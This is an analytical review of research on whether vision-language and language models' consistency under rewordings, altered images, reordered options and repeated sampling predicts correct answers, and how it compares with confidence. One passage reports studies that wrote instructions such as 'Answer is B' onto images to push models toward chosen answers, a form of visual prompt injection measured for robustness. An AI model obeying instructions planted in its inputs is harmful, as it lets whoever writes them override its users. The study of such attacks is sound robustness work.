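The correlation of 0.99 on MMLU is not decisive, because the 15 models had accuracies from 27% to 88%. Over such a wide range, consistency and accuracy would be very highly correlated even if each model's three answers were unrelated.

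A fairer test corrects each model's agreement for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, using three unrelated answers of the same accuracy as the baseline. Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 0 because its three answers matched on 8.8% of the questions, just as often as unrelated answers would. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores highest, at about 0.60. Across all 15 models, the corrected score still correlates with accuracy at about 0.96. The weakest models repeated themselves hardly more than chance would predict and the better ones much more, so the correlation doesn't arise only because accurate answers match more often by chance.

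Formatting may explain part of this contrast. van Sprang and colleagues marked an answer as wrong if their software couldn't read it, and weak models probably produce such answers more often.

Among the nine models with accuracies above 70%, plain consistency still has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, but the corrected score has a correlation of only about 0.2. With so few models, the true correlation for the corrected score could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive. Still, these are the models someone might consider using, and there is little sign that the more accurate ones are more consistent than their accuracy alone would make them.

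When a model is very accurate, its consistency may add little information beyond its accuracy. van Sprang and colleagues also wrote 150 new puzzles in which the model has to solve a set of simple equations. GPT-5-mini solved 98.7% of them as text, 97.3% as pictures and 95.3% in the mixed format. All three of its answers matched on 91.9% of the puzzles. Unrelated answers with the same accuracies would have matched on 91.5%, so the high consistency is almost entirely what the accuracies imply. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and plain agreement will be even less informative on tests where newer models make fewer errors.

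Reordering the answer options gives a similar result. For *FREAK*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) made realistic pictures with one detail that contradicts common sense, such as a traffic light with the red lamp at the bottom. They gave 23 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the pictures, each with its options in six different orders. Average accuracy was only 29% to 46%. Their consistency score is the share of questions that a model gets right in every order. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.80, but the score already includes accuracy.

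Dividing that score by accuracy removes much of the built-in link. The result is the share of a model's right answers that come from questions it got right in all six orders. This share has a correlation of about 0.35 with accuracy, and the interval just includes zero. The models' accuracies are fairly close together, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Phi-4-multimodal were both right about 37% of the time, but Qwen got 30.4% of the questions right in every order and Phi only 19.2%.

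### A negative correlation in text-only models

The largest model-level study tested text-only models and found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate among larger models but less accurate among smaller ones. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, each in its original wording and five rewordings by GPT-4o mini. They measured consistency as the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer to all six wordings. With each model on each benchmark as one data point, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller ones.

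Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models capture too little of a question's meaning for its wording to affect their answers. They admit that this doesn't explain why the models whose answers change least are also wrong most often.

A tendency to choose the same option every time would explain both the high consistency and the low accuracy. The rewordings left the options in their original order, so a model that always answers "1" would appear perfectly consistent but be right only about a quarter of the time.

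There is good evidence that some of the models chose the same option every time. Six of the smaller ones, from five different developers, had almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, such as 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA. Random guessing would score about 25% on all of these. To depart from 25% by the same amounts on the same benchmarks, the six models must have given nearly the same answers, and the simplest explanation is that they all kept choosing the same option. A few models also had a consistency close to 100%.

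A few models that always choose the same option can reverse a correlation. Suppose five models have accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and consistencies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, respectively. The correlation is 1. Adding two models that always choose the same option, each with an accuracy of 24% and a consistency of 100%, changes the correlation to −0.50.

So the negative result may be very weak evidence about the other small models. Leaving out the six suspicious models, or repeating the test with the options shuffled, would help check this. Either way, the result is a serious warning for anyone who ranks models without an answer key, because a model that ignores the question can rank first.

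### Related models and uneven questions

The models in these studies are also not fully independent of one another. Eight of Gu and colleagues' 11 models belong to just two families, Qwen and InternVL, and models in a family often share training data and components. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurs parts of the image to measure how much six models' answers depend on them. The models tended to be insensitive to the image on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 between two models of the same family and 0.37 between models of different families. If models in a family also fail on the same questions, the 11 models provide less evidence than 11 unrelated ones would, and the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

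A single unusual model can also strongly affect the correlation. On the VOC2007 images, the correlation is 0.92 across all eleven models but falls to 0.77 without Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, an early model that had by far the lowest consistency score and was right only 24% of the time. The other ten were right 59% to 95% of the time.

Differences in difficulty can create a correlation too. *VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on 2,720 questions about crowded paintings. Its yes/no questions come in opposite pairs, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?", so a consistent model has to answer yes to one and no to the other. Models contradicted themselves more often as the questions became more complex. Guessing the answer to one question in each pair and giving the opposite answer to the other would get half the pairs right. On questions that need reasoning, most models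 did only slightly better than that, and some of the smaller ones did worse.

Harder questions therefore lower both accuracy and consistency. This matters for studies that pool several benchmarks, such as the one by Lunardi and colleagues. Because every model scores higher on both measures on an easy benchmark than on a hard one, the pooled data can show a positive correlation even if the more accurate models are no more consistent on any single benchmark.

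Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions when we compare question formats instead of models. In the ConBench study, GPT-4o was right on about 79% of yes/no questions but only 53% of free-form ones, while the share of its answers that matched its description of the image rose from 58% to 66%. In 11 of the 14 models, this share rose from yes/no to multiple-choice questions and again to free-form ones, although accuracy generally fell. This is probably because a model can correctly guess "yes" about something its description left out or got wrong.

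### Choosing a model and trusting an answer

Even an imperfect correlation can help someone choose a model without an answer key. Picking the model with the highest consistency score on each of Gu and colleagues' six sets of questions would have identified the most accurate model only once. But on average, the chosen model would have been about 4 percentage points less accurate than the best one, compared with about 13 points for a model picked at random. The worst choice would have been on the VOC2007 images, where Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest consistency score but was right 84% of the time, against 95% for InternVL-3.0.

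The choice of model would also depend on which variants were compared. Van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models, and GPT-5-mini was the most consistent across text, pictures and mixtures of the two. When they compared the text with ten pictures of it in different fonts, sizes and colours, InternVL3-14B came first and GPT-5-mini third.

A pattern across models may not hold within any one model, so it isn't enough to justify trusting a particular answer. Assuming that it does hold would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals (here, answers) from averages over groups (here, models).

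The inference fails because the correlation is calculated from only two numbers per model, its accuracy and its consistency. These numbers don't identify which of the model's answers were both stable and right. If some of its errors moved from unstable items to stable ones while both numbers stayed the same, the correlation would not change, but the model's stable answers would be less reliable. The two numbers limit how many errors could move in this way, but often many could.

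Models that are almost equally consistent can differ in how often their consistent answers are wrong. On MMLU, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from Google, gave the same answer in all three formats on 75% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so on 74%. About 5% of Gemini's consistent answers were wrong, compared with 16% of Qwen's.

Phi-4, a more extreme case, was stable on only 9% of the questions, perhaps partly because of badly formatted answers, but 93% of those stable answers were correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is far better by either average, yet a stable answer from Phi-4 was more likely to be correct.

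To test whether a model's stable answers are more often right, researchers have to compare them with the same model's unstable answers. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) does this for the BLIP model by plotting its accuracy on the original questions against how consistently it answered up to five rewordings of each.

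## Within one model, are stable answers more often correct?

Stable answers are more often correct in the models for which researchers have published the comparison, though unstable answers are often right too. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the fullest figures. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every altered image and every rewording of a question, it was right about 89% of the time, compared with about 66% on all other items.

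### How often answers change

Rosenfeld and colleagues took their items from four benchmarks: 7,600 from NaturalBench, about 14,000 from SeedBench (multiple-choice questions on scenes, objects and counting), 5,000 from TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) and 5,000 from DocVQA (questions about images of documents). They tested stability separately under altered images, rewordings and, for multilingual models, translations. They counted an item as unstable if even one answer deviated.

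| Model, on NaturalBench | Altered images that changed the answer | Items with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the open models, changed its answers least, possibly because it shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels. At that size, a two-pixel shift in an image originally 1,024 pixels wide becomes less than one pixel and may have little effect on the model. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once on 34% to 38% of items, a rate similar to that on NaturalBench.

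The two closed models, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash from the winter of 2024–25, answered only 560 items and are now old. Newer models also change their answers when a picture changes slightly. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used multi-step science questions and made the pictures brighter or darker by about half a photographic stop. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%. These rates seem to count every question whose answer changed at least once over repeated random shifts in brightness. Closed models can also give different answers to an identical request, so brightness may not explain every change.

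Claude Opus 4.8 got 91.8% of the unaltered questions right and 8.2% wrong. Its answers were unstable on 21.7% of the questions. Even if every wrong answer was unstable, the original answer was both unstable and correct on at least 13.5% of the questions, which is 62% of the unstable items. As a model becomes more accurate, a larger share of its unstable answers will be right, unless its flips also become rare.

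### Accuracy with and without stability

Rosenfeld and colleagues report what share of NaturalBench items were stable for Qwen2.5-VL-7B under each set of changes, and how accurate the model was on those items. Its accuracy on all items was 78.7%. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

| Stable under | Share of items | Right among these | Right among the rest | Share of all errors that were stable |
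|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 67% | 85% | 66% | 47% |
| Altered images | 71% | 88% | 56% | 40% |
| Translations | 61% | 87% | 66% | 37% |
| Altered images and rewordings | 55% | 89% | 66% | 28% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% | 18% |

In the row for altered images and rewordings, 55 of every 100 items were stable, and the model was right on 89% of those, or about 49. It was right on 78.7 items overall, so it got about 30 of the other 45 right, or 66%. Of the 21.3 items it got wrong, about 6 were stable, or 28%.

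About 62% of the model's right answers were stable, compared with 28% of its wrong ones. Stability is therefore real but not overwhelming evidence of correctness. It raises the odds that an answer is right from about 3.7 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

Adding more tests helped little. Requiring stability under rewordings as well as altered images removed 16 of every 100 items and raised accuracy by one point. The model was right on roughly 85% of the removed items, so the stricter rule mostly discarded correct answers. Adding the translations removed another 12 items, and the model was right on roughly 80% of those. Both percentages are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

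These figures also show that a model's answers to different variants are far from independent. If the answers to the original image and its 27 altered versions were independent draws with 78.7% accuracy, only about one item in 800 would be stable, and almost every stable answer would be right. But 71% of the items were stable, and 12% of the stable answers were wrong. Twenty-eight matching answers are much weaker evidence of correctness than they would be if they were independent, because whatever leads the model to an answer on one version usually leads it to the same answer on the others.

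The table is limited evidence because it covers one model with 7 billion parameters and one benchmark, on which every question has two options. It also puts visually stable items at 71%, while the flip rates imply 64%, so the two calculations may not have used the same changes. Part of the difference in accuracy may also come from mixing easy and hard kinds of question. On SeedBench, sideways shifts changed the answer at least once on 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. If counting is also harder, stable answers will be more accurate overall even if stability doesn't predict accuracy within either kind. Someone who asks a model only to count things could then find stability less useful than the table suggests.

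### Small models and the answers of a larger one

If some items are hard for most models, one model's stability should help predict another model's correctness, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that it does. The open models only partly agreed on which items were stable, with correlations from 0.11 (between LLaVA-1.5 and either Qwen model) to 0.35 (between the two Qwen models). But together, their stability patterns predicted many of the items that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly.

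For each NaturalBench item, the researchers recorded whether the open models' answers stayed stable under each type of change. They then trained a linear classifier, which adds up these stability features using fitted weights, to predict whether Gemini's answer was right. They trained it on three-quarters of the items and tested it on the rest.

Gemini answered 82% of the items correctly. The classifier picked out 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it picked were correct (its precision). At the same precision, selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence found only 21% of the correct ones. When the confidence threshold was loosened to find 40%, precision was 87%.

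The classifier accepted about 36% of all answers. The error rate was 8% among the accepted answers, compared with 18% overall. Gemini was still right on about 76% of the answers the classifier rejected.

The classifier measured how hard each item is for models in general, without using Gemini's answers to altered images. Some of the link between stability and correctness must therefore come from the item rather than from how one particular model arrived at its answer. The method also needs an answer key to mark Gemini's answers on the training items. A company with a million unlabelled documents would have to label some first, or hope that a classifier trained on NaturalBench works on its documents.

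### Decision margins

Why would moving a picture by two pixels reveal anything about whether an answer is right? The most common explanation involves the decision margin, which measures how strongly a model prefers its chosen answer to the alternative. For yes/no questions, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, define it as

m = log P(yes) − log P(no).

The model answers "yes" when the margin is positive and "no" when it is negative. A 95% probability of "yes" gives a margin of 2.94, and a 55% probability gives 0.20. Suppose a small change to the image lowers both margins by 0.5. The first falls to 2.44, which is still a 92% probability of "yes", but the second falls to −0.30, so the answer flips to "no".

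So if answers with small margins flip more often, and wrong answers tend to have small margins, stable answers will be right more often. Good evidence supports both premises.

Wang and colleagues tested four vision-language models on four yes/no benchmarks, adding an unrelated Wikipedia passage after each question. This changed between 2% and 21% of the answers, depending on the model and benchmark. In every case, answers with smaller original margins changed more often.

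For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether some object is in the picture, the new margin was roughly 0.55 times the old one, minus 1.05. A "yes" therefore survived only if its original margin was above about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 87%. A "no" has a negative margin, which the formula always keeps negative. In this test, then, stability is some evidence that a "yes" was firm, but almost no evidence that a "no" was. Other changes can also push answers in one direction. When Wani and colleagues rotated or rescaled POPE images, most of the new errors were correct "yes" answers that turned into "no".

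Reordering the options of text-only questions gives a similar result. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 language models on 12 benchmarks and measured the gap between the probabilities of the top two options. If you pick at random one item whose answer flipped and one whose answer didn't, the flipped item has the smaller gap about 85% of the time in the typical case.

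For models that reason in writing before they answer, a near-tie between possible next words can come long before the answer. Jung and colleagues compared the text that two open models wrote about an original image and about a slightly altered one that led to a different answer. Where the two texts diverged, the probabilities of the two most likely next words or word fragments differed by less than 0.3 in 93% of cases, compared with 12% at other points. In one example, the texts were identical until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", a choice unrelated to the content of the picture, and they ended with different predictions about a robot's next action. This suggests that instability in a reasoning model may be a weaker sign of doubt about the answer, since a near-tie between two synonyms can be enough to start a different line of reasoning.

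The evidence that wrong answers have smaller margins comes from text-only models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) asked models the same questions before and after compressing them, mostly by storing their internal numbers at lower precision. They measured the margin as the difference in probability between the top two options. For Llama2-70b on the MMLU exam questions, it averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Across all 25 combinations of five models and five compression methods, a larger share of wrong answers than right ones changed. But for the smallest Llama2 model on a set of hard science questions, the margins were nearly the same, at 0.042 for right answers and 0.039 for wrong ones.

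A margin measures how strongly the model prefers an answer, not whether the answer is right. Ok and colleagues looked separately at items that a model got wrong in every order of the options. Among these, too, the model's answer tended to flip when margins were small. It kept the same wrong answer throughout when they were large, so confident errors were as stable as confident correct answers.

In the butterfly example, tiny shifts changed the model's probability by a large amount. A change that large can overturn even an answer that had a wide margin on the original image.

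### How much is just confidence?

If margins explain most of the association, then stability is largely an indirect measure of confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the related idea that visual stability and stability under rewording are correlated (at 0.26) only because both depend on the model's confidence.

They calculated how much knowing the entropy of the answers to altered images reduces uncertainty about the entropy of the answers to altered questions, a measure called mutual information. Among items with similar confidence, the mutual information was only 0.276 times as large, so confidence accounts for nearly three-quarters of the information the two kinds of stability share.

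They take the remaining quarter as a sign of a direct relationship, but it could also be an artefact of the method. They sorted confidence into ten bins, and items within a bin still differ in confidence. Estimates of mutual information also tend to be too high when the data are divided among many bins, and conditioning on confidence divides them further. However, the ratio hardly changed when they varied the number of bins.

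Visual stability correlated more strongly with confidence (0.76) than stability under rewording did (0.28). Rewordings may add variation of their own, for example by slightly changing what the question means. Visual stability was also the best single predictor of correctness in the accuracy table, as one would expect if stability predicts correctness mainly because it reflects confidence.

But the 0.276 concerns only the link between two kinds of stability. It doesn't show whether a stable answer is more likely to be right than an unstable one given with the same confidence, which matters to anyone deciding which answers to accept.

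### Changes for the better

Wani and colleagues provide a second check on the item-level claim, using Qwen3-VL-2B on SeedBench. They count right and wrong answers before and after each change, which lets us compare how often each kind flips.

Sideways shifts changed about 6.2% of 27,944 answers, or roughly 1,730. Of these, 694 went from right to wrong, 618 went from wrong to right, and about 420 went from one wrong option to another. Originally, 17,232 answers were right and 10,712 were wrong, so the shifts changed about 4% of the right answers and about 10% of the wrong ones.

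This is also why the gains and losses nearly cancel. Dutta and colleagues saw the same balance in compressed models and at first found it puzzling. There are usually more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer can be corrected only by changing to the one right option. But wrong answers change more often, and they change to the right option more often than chance would predict. When a sideways shift changed one of Qwen's wrong answers, the new answer was right about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three other options, so the right answer must often have been the model's second choice.

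In the same counts, when the answer to a shifted image matched the original answer, the original was right 63% of the time, barely more than the model's overall 62%. A single match is almno evidence that an answer is correct, since the two answers match 94% of the time anyway. When they differed, the original was right only about 40% of the time, so a single mismatch is a strong warning. It gives little reason to prefer either answer, though, because the new one was right about 36% of the time.

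Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips no longer balance when the change badly damages the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench, another multiple-choice benchmark. Mild corruption turned 1.8% of the answers from right to wrong, and severe corruption turned 6.3%. The share that went from wrong to right stayed between 1.1% and 1.8%. A group of all-or-nothing changes, such as turning the image upside down or inverting its colours, turned 12.3% of the answers from right to wrong and 1.6% from wrong to right. Any accurate model would show some of this imbalance because it has few errors to correct. But severe corruption also removes information that the model needs, so a flip reflects the damage to the picture more than the quality of the original answer.

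Text written on the image is a special case because it pushes the model towards a particular answer. Wani and colleagues added phrases such as "Answer is B", always naming an option the model had not chosen. This changed 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random characters and 4.3% for an empty box, so most of the effect came from the instruction and not from covering part of the picture. The phrases changed 10.7% of right answers and about 33% of wrong ones. Part of that difference arises because only a wrong answer can be pushed towards the correct option, and phrases naming that option succeeded up to two-thirds of the time.

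Rosenfeld and colleagues found that text in an image can raise or lower accuracy, depending on its content. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", accuracy fell from 73% to 52% when the words in the image were "Answer 'No'", and rose to 81% when they were "Answer 'Yes'". When the options were labelled A and B, the same words made almost no difference.

### Movement behind a stable answer

A model's internal processing can change even when its answer doesn't. The model turns an image and a question into long lists of numbers, called representations. Wani and colleagues measured how far these representations moved when they altered the image, and compared this with the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated images.

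In Qwen3-VL-2B, a sideways shift moved the representation of the answer by about 4% of that distance, and a 30-degree rotation by about 9%. An instruction written on the image moved it by 78%, even though about four in five answers stayed the same. The researchers conclude that checking answers alone can hide instability.

That conclusion is convincing for written instructions in this small model, but less so in general. The 78% comes from answers that the model wrote in its own words, so it partly reflects changes of wording, and the average includes cases in which the answer flipped. On the same measure, Gemma-3-4B moved by only about 18%. Some movement is also appropriate, because a model that reads a sentence written across an image should represent that image differently from the original. Showing that such movement matters for correctness would require comparing stable answers that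 had large internal shifts with stable answers that had small ones, to see which were more accurate, and these averages don't separate the two groups.

The size of the internal shift doesn't reliably predict flips either. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that changes that flipped the answer moved the representations further than changes that didn't, though for altered images the difference shrank in the model's last layers. Jung and colleagues found that the shifts were almost the same size for flips and non-flips (15.2 and 15.6) but differed in direction. This fits the margin explanation, in which a large shift changes the answer only if it moves the model towards another answer.

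The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Stable Evidence, Unstable Decisions*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested four models on brain scans that always contained the lesion but varied in scale and in how much of the surrounding area they included. The models' decisions flipped in up to 75% of cases, often even though the models selected largely the same slices of the scan as evidence.

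### Larger models

Wani and colleagues tested eight models from three families on SeedBench and found that stability did not improve with model size.

| Model | Accuracy | Items with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
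| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The 32B model's low accuracy is probably due to the scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the options instead of reading the model's written answer. Wani and colleagues don't rely on that model. Among the other seven models, the smallest in each family was the least accurate and had the fewest unstable items. The results on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, were similar.

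This goes against the positive correlations that most studies find between models. Without the 32B model, the correlation between accuracy and the share of stable items is about −0.35, but with seven models the true correlation could easily be zero or positive. The most stable model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, was right only 33% of the time on questions with four options, so much of its stability may come from a bias toward certain options. Comparisons between families are also rough, because each family resizes images differently and a 16-pixel shift is a bigger change for some models than others.

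Even if a larger model is less stable than a smaller one, its stable answers could still be more accurate than its unstable ones. But this difference is less useful when few answers are stable. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than its smaller version, but someone who accepted only its stable answers would have had to set aside two-thirds of the questions.

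## Is consistency a better guide than confidence to which answers to trust?

Keeping a model's stable answers and setting the rest aside is a form of selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its answer is judged unreliable. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Any score can be used to choose which answers to keep. The obvious alternative to consistency is the model's confidence, usually the probability it gave to the words of its answer, which requires no extra queries. If consistency neither predicts accuracy better than confidence nor improves the prediction when the two are combined, there is little reason to ask every question several times.

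Two quantities describe a rule for abstaining. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Take ten imaginary questions, each with five rewordings:

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Rewordings with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.98 | 5 |
| 2 | Right | 0.95 | 5 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.93 | 2 |
| 4 | Right | 0.90 | 4 |
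| 5 | Right | 0.85 | 5 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.80 | 5 |
| 7 | Right | 0.70 | 3 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.60 | 1 |
| 9 | Right | 0.50 | 4 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.40 | 0 |

Answering every question gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. Keeping only answers with at least 0.85 confidence gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, since one of those five answers is wrong. Keeping only answers that the model repeated on at least four rewordings gives 60% coverage and 17% risk.

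AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Confidence ranks 17 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.71. Agreement ranks 18 correctly and ties on three, for 0.81.

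Agreement has the better AUROC, but confidence is the better choice here for someone who can't tolerate any errors. A confidence threshold that keeps only questions 1 and 2 brings the risk to zero. No agreement threshold can do this, because the model gave the same wrong answer to question 6 all five times, which passes even the strictest threshold of five out of five.

### Testing an answer with new questions

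Zaid Khan and Yun Fu developed a consistency check for VQA models whose internals are hidden from the user, in *Consistency and Uncertainty*. It needs no answer key and has four steps:

1. Ask the model the original question about the image and record its answer.
2. Give the image and that answer, but not the original question, to a small question generator, which writes a question that ought to have this answer.
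3. Ask the model the new question about the same image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The consistency is the fraction of new questions that get the original answer.

The generator was a version of BLIP trained to produce questions from answers. The models tested were ALBEF and BLIP, with about 200 million parameters each, and BLIP-2, with 11 billion. The test questions came from VQA v2, which resembles the models' training data; OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge; and AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool VQA models.

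Confidence alone worked well only on VQA v2, where BLIP made almost no errors once it abstained on the 40% of questions with the lowest confidence. On the other two datasets, abstaining on half the questions still left an error rate of about 40%.

Accuracy rose with consistency on all three datasets, though the link was weakest on AdVQA. On OK-VQA, BLIP could answer 25% of all questions at a risk of 20% when it used its confidence to choose which to answer. Among questions where it gave the same answer all five times, it could answer 44% of them at the same risk. On AdVQA, the same restriction raised coverage from 51% to 53% at a risk of 40%, but lowered it from 9% to 4% at a risk of 30%.

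The 44% is a share of the stable questions, which made up only about 40% of OK-VQA. It comes to about 18% of all the questions, which is fewer than BLIP could answer using confidence alone. Discarding only the questions whose answer was never repeated does slightly better than confidence alone. It removes about 12% of the dataset and raises coverage from 25% to about 26% at 20% risk, and from 61% to about 65% at 40% risk. These are estimates from rounded figures, but they suggest that consistency was more useful for discarding BLIP's worst answers than for identifying its best.

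Many of the generated questions weren't rewordings. For a surfing picture and the answer "water", the generator produced "where is the surfboard?", and for the answer "1", it produced "what is white on the ground?" Khan and Fu were surprised that the method worked anyway.

Consistency probably works as a guide because it tests whether the answer fits the picture, as well as whether the wording matters. When the answer is right, the generator can usually base a question on something in the picture, and the model tends to give the same answer again. When the answer is "unicorns" and there are no unicorns, the generator has to produce a question like "what animals are painted on the surfboard?", and the model may well give a different answer. Bad questions also make right answers less consistent, but the ranking still holds as long as the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones.

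### When agreement repeats confidence

Most later studies measure consistency by asking a model the same question several times with random sampling. For one-word answers, this mostly measures confidence again. If a model gives "couch" a probability of 0.7, about seven in ten samples will be "couch", so ten calls give a rough estimate of a probability that was already available from the first call.

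Research on medical images provides good evidence that confidence can be the better guide. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight measures of uncertainty on 12 models, which gave brief answers to 1,680 multiple-choice questions. Confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option's letter, was among the best measures for 11 of the 12 models. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for consistency, measured as agreement among ten randomly sampled answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, confidence scored 0.64 and consistency 0.57.

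They also added a wrong option, "None of the options is correct", to each question and recorded which correct answers changed. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the answer letter on the original question predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.80. A single call therefore provided much of the information that a consistency test would have.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study drew ten answers per question from three older open models. On 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, agreement among the answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, compared with only 0.53 to 0.55 for the probability of the answer. Agreement had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness. The number of separate clusters of attention had a correlation of only 0.001, although many people take it as a good sign when a model's attention is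 focused on a few parts of the picture. When all ten answers agreed, 91% were right.

Confidence may be a poor guide only on that test. On VQA v2 and TextVQA, the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.89 for two of the three models, about as good as agreement was on POPE.

Resampling also may not expose errors in the way Mann and colleagues describe. In one example, a model shown three baseball players answers "four" with a probability of 92%. They argue that resampling would reveal the error because the model would sometimes answer "three" instead. But their sampling method draws only from the most likely words, stopping once these add up to 90% of the probability. "Four" exceeds 90% on its own, so if the model answers in one word, all ten tries will produce "four".

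### Models that reason before answering

Agreement has a clear advantage over confidence when a model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually settles the answer before the model states it, so the final words are highly predictable even when they are wrong. Suppose a model reasons through a question ten times and concludes "two" six times and "three" four times, writing each answer with a probability of 0.99. Its confidence is 0.99, but its agreement is only 0.6.

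In symbols, the overall probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning),

where the sum runs over all the lines of reasoning the model might follow. The probability of the final words gives only the last factor, and only for one line of reasoning. Agreement across tries estimates the whole sum.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B by asking it to answer directly and then to reason step by step. They scored how well each signal ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

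| Test | Probability, direct | Agreement, direct | Probability, reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| MathVista | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

On all four tests, probability ranked answers better when the model answered directly, and agreement ranked them better when it reasoned. Reasoning made both signals much worse on the Pet images, where the task is to name the breed. For a version of the model trained to reason, the gap on MathVista was even larger, with 0.01 for probability and 0.77 for agreement.

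Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on 3,900 OK-VQA items where the model's reasoning mentioned the final answer. They blanked out each mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Blanking out the same amount of randomly chosen text raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence that mentioning an answer during reasoning inflates the model's confidence in that answer.

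The difference between direct and reasoned answers explains why Fazla and colleagues, whose models answered briefly, found confidence so hard to beat. It also matters in practice because many current models reason by default. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) points out that some companies, including OpenAI for its GPT-5 models, don't give users the models' probabilities, so those users can't use them to measure confidence.

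### When changing the input adds something

Agreement across redrawn charts, already a better guide than agreement across random tries, can also beat confidence. Khanbayov and Kurban compared it with the average log-probability of the words in the answer:

| Model | AUROC, probability | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.88 | 0.91 |

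The difference for the 3B model is within the margin of error. Combining the two signals raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10 over probability alone on all three models. This is the most direct evidence that stability can give a user information about an answer that confidence doesn't.

Agreement does well partly because they count an item as right only when the model read more than half of its eight drawings correctly. If the most common answer appears on four drawings or fewer, the item almost always counts as wrong and also gets a low agreement score. About half of the 7B model's wrong items are like this. When these items are excluded, the published counts imply an AUROC for agreement of about 0.74 instead of 0.86. The definition doesn't help probability in this way, so comparing the two favours agreement. Their comparison between redrawing and resampling also favours agreement.

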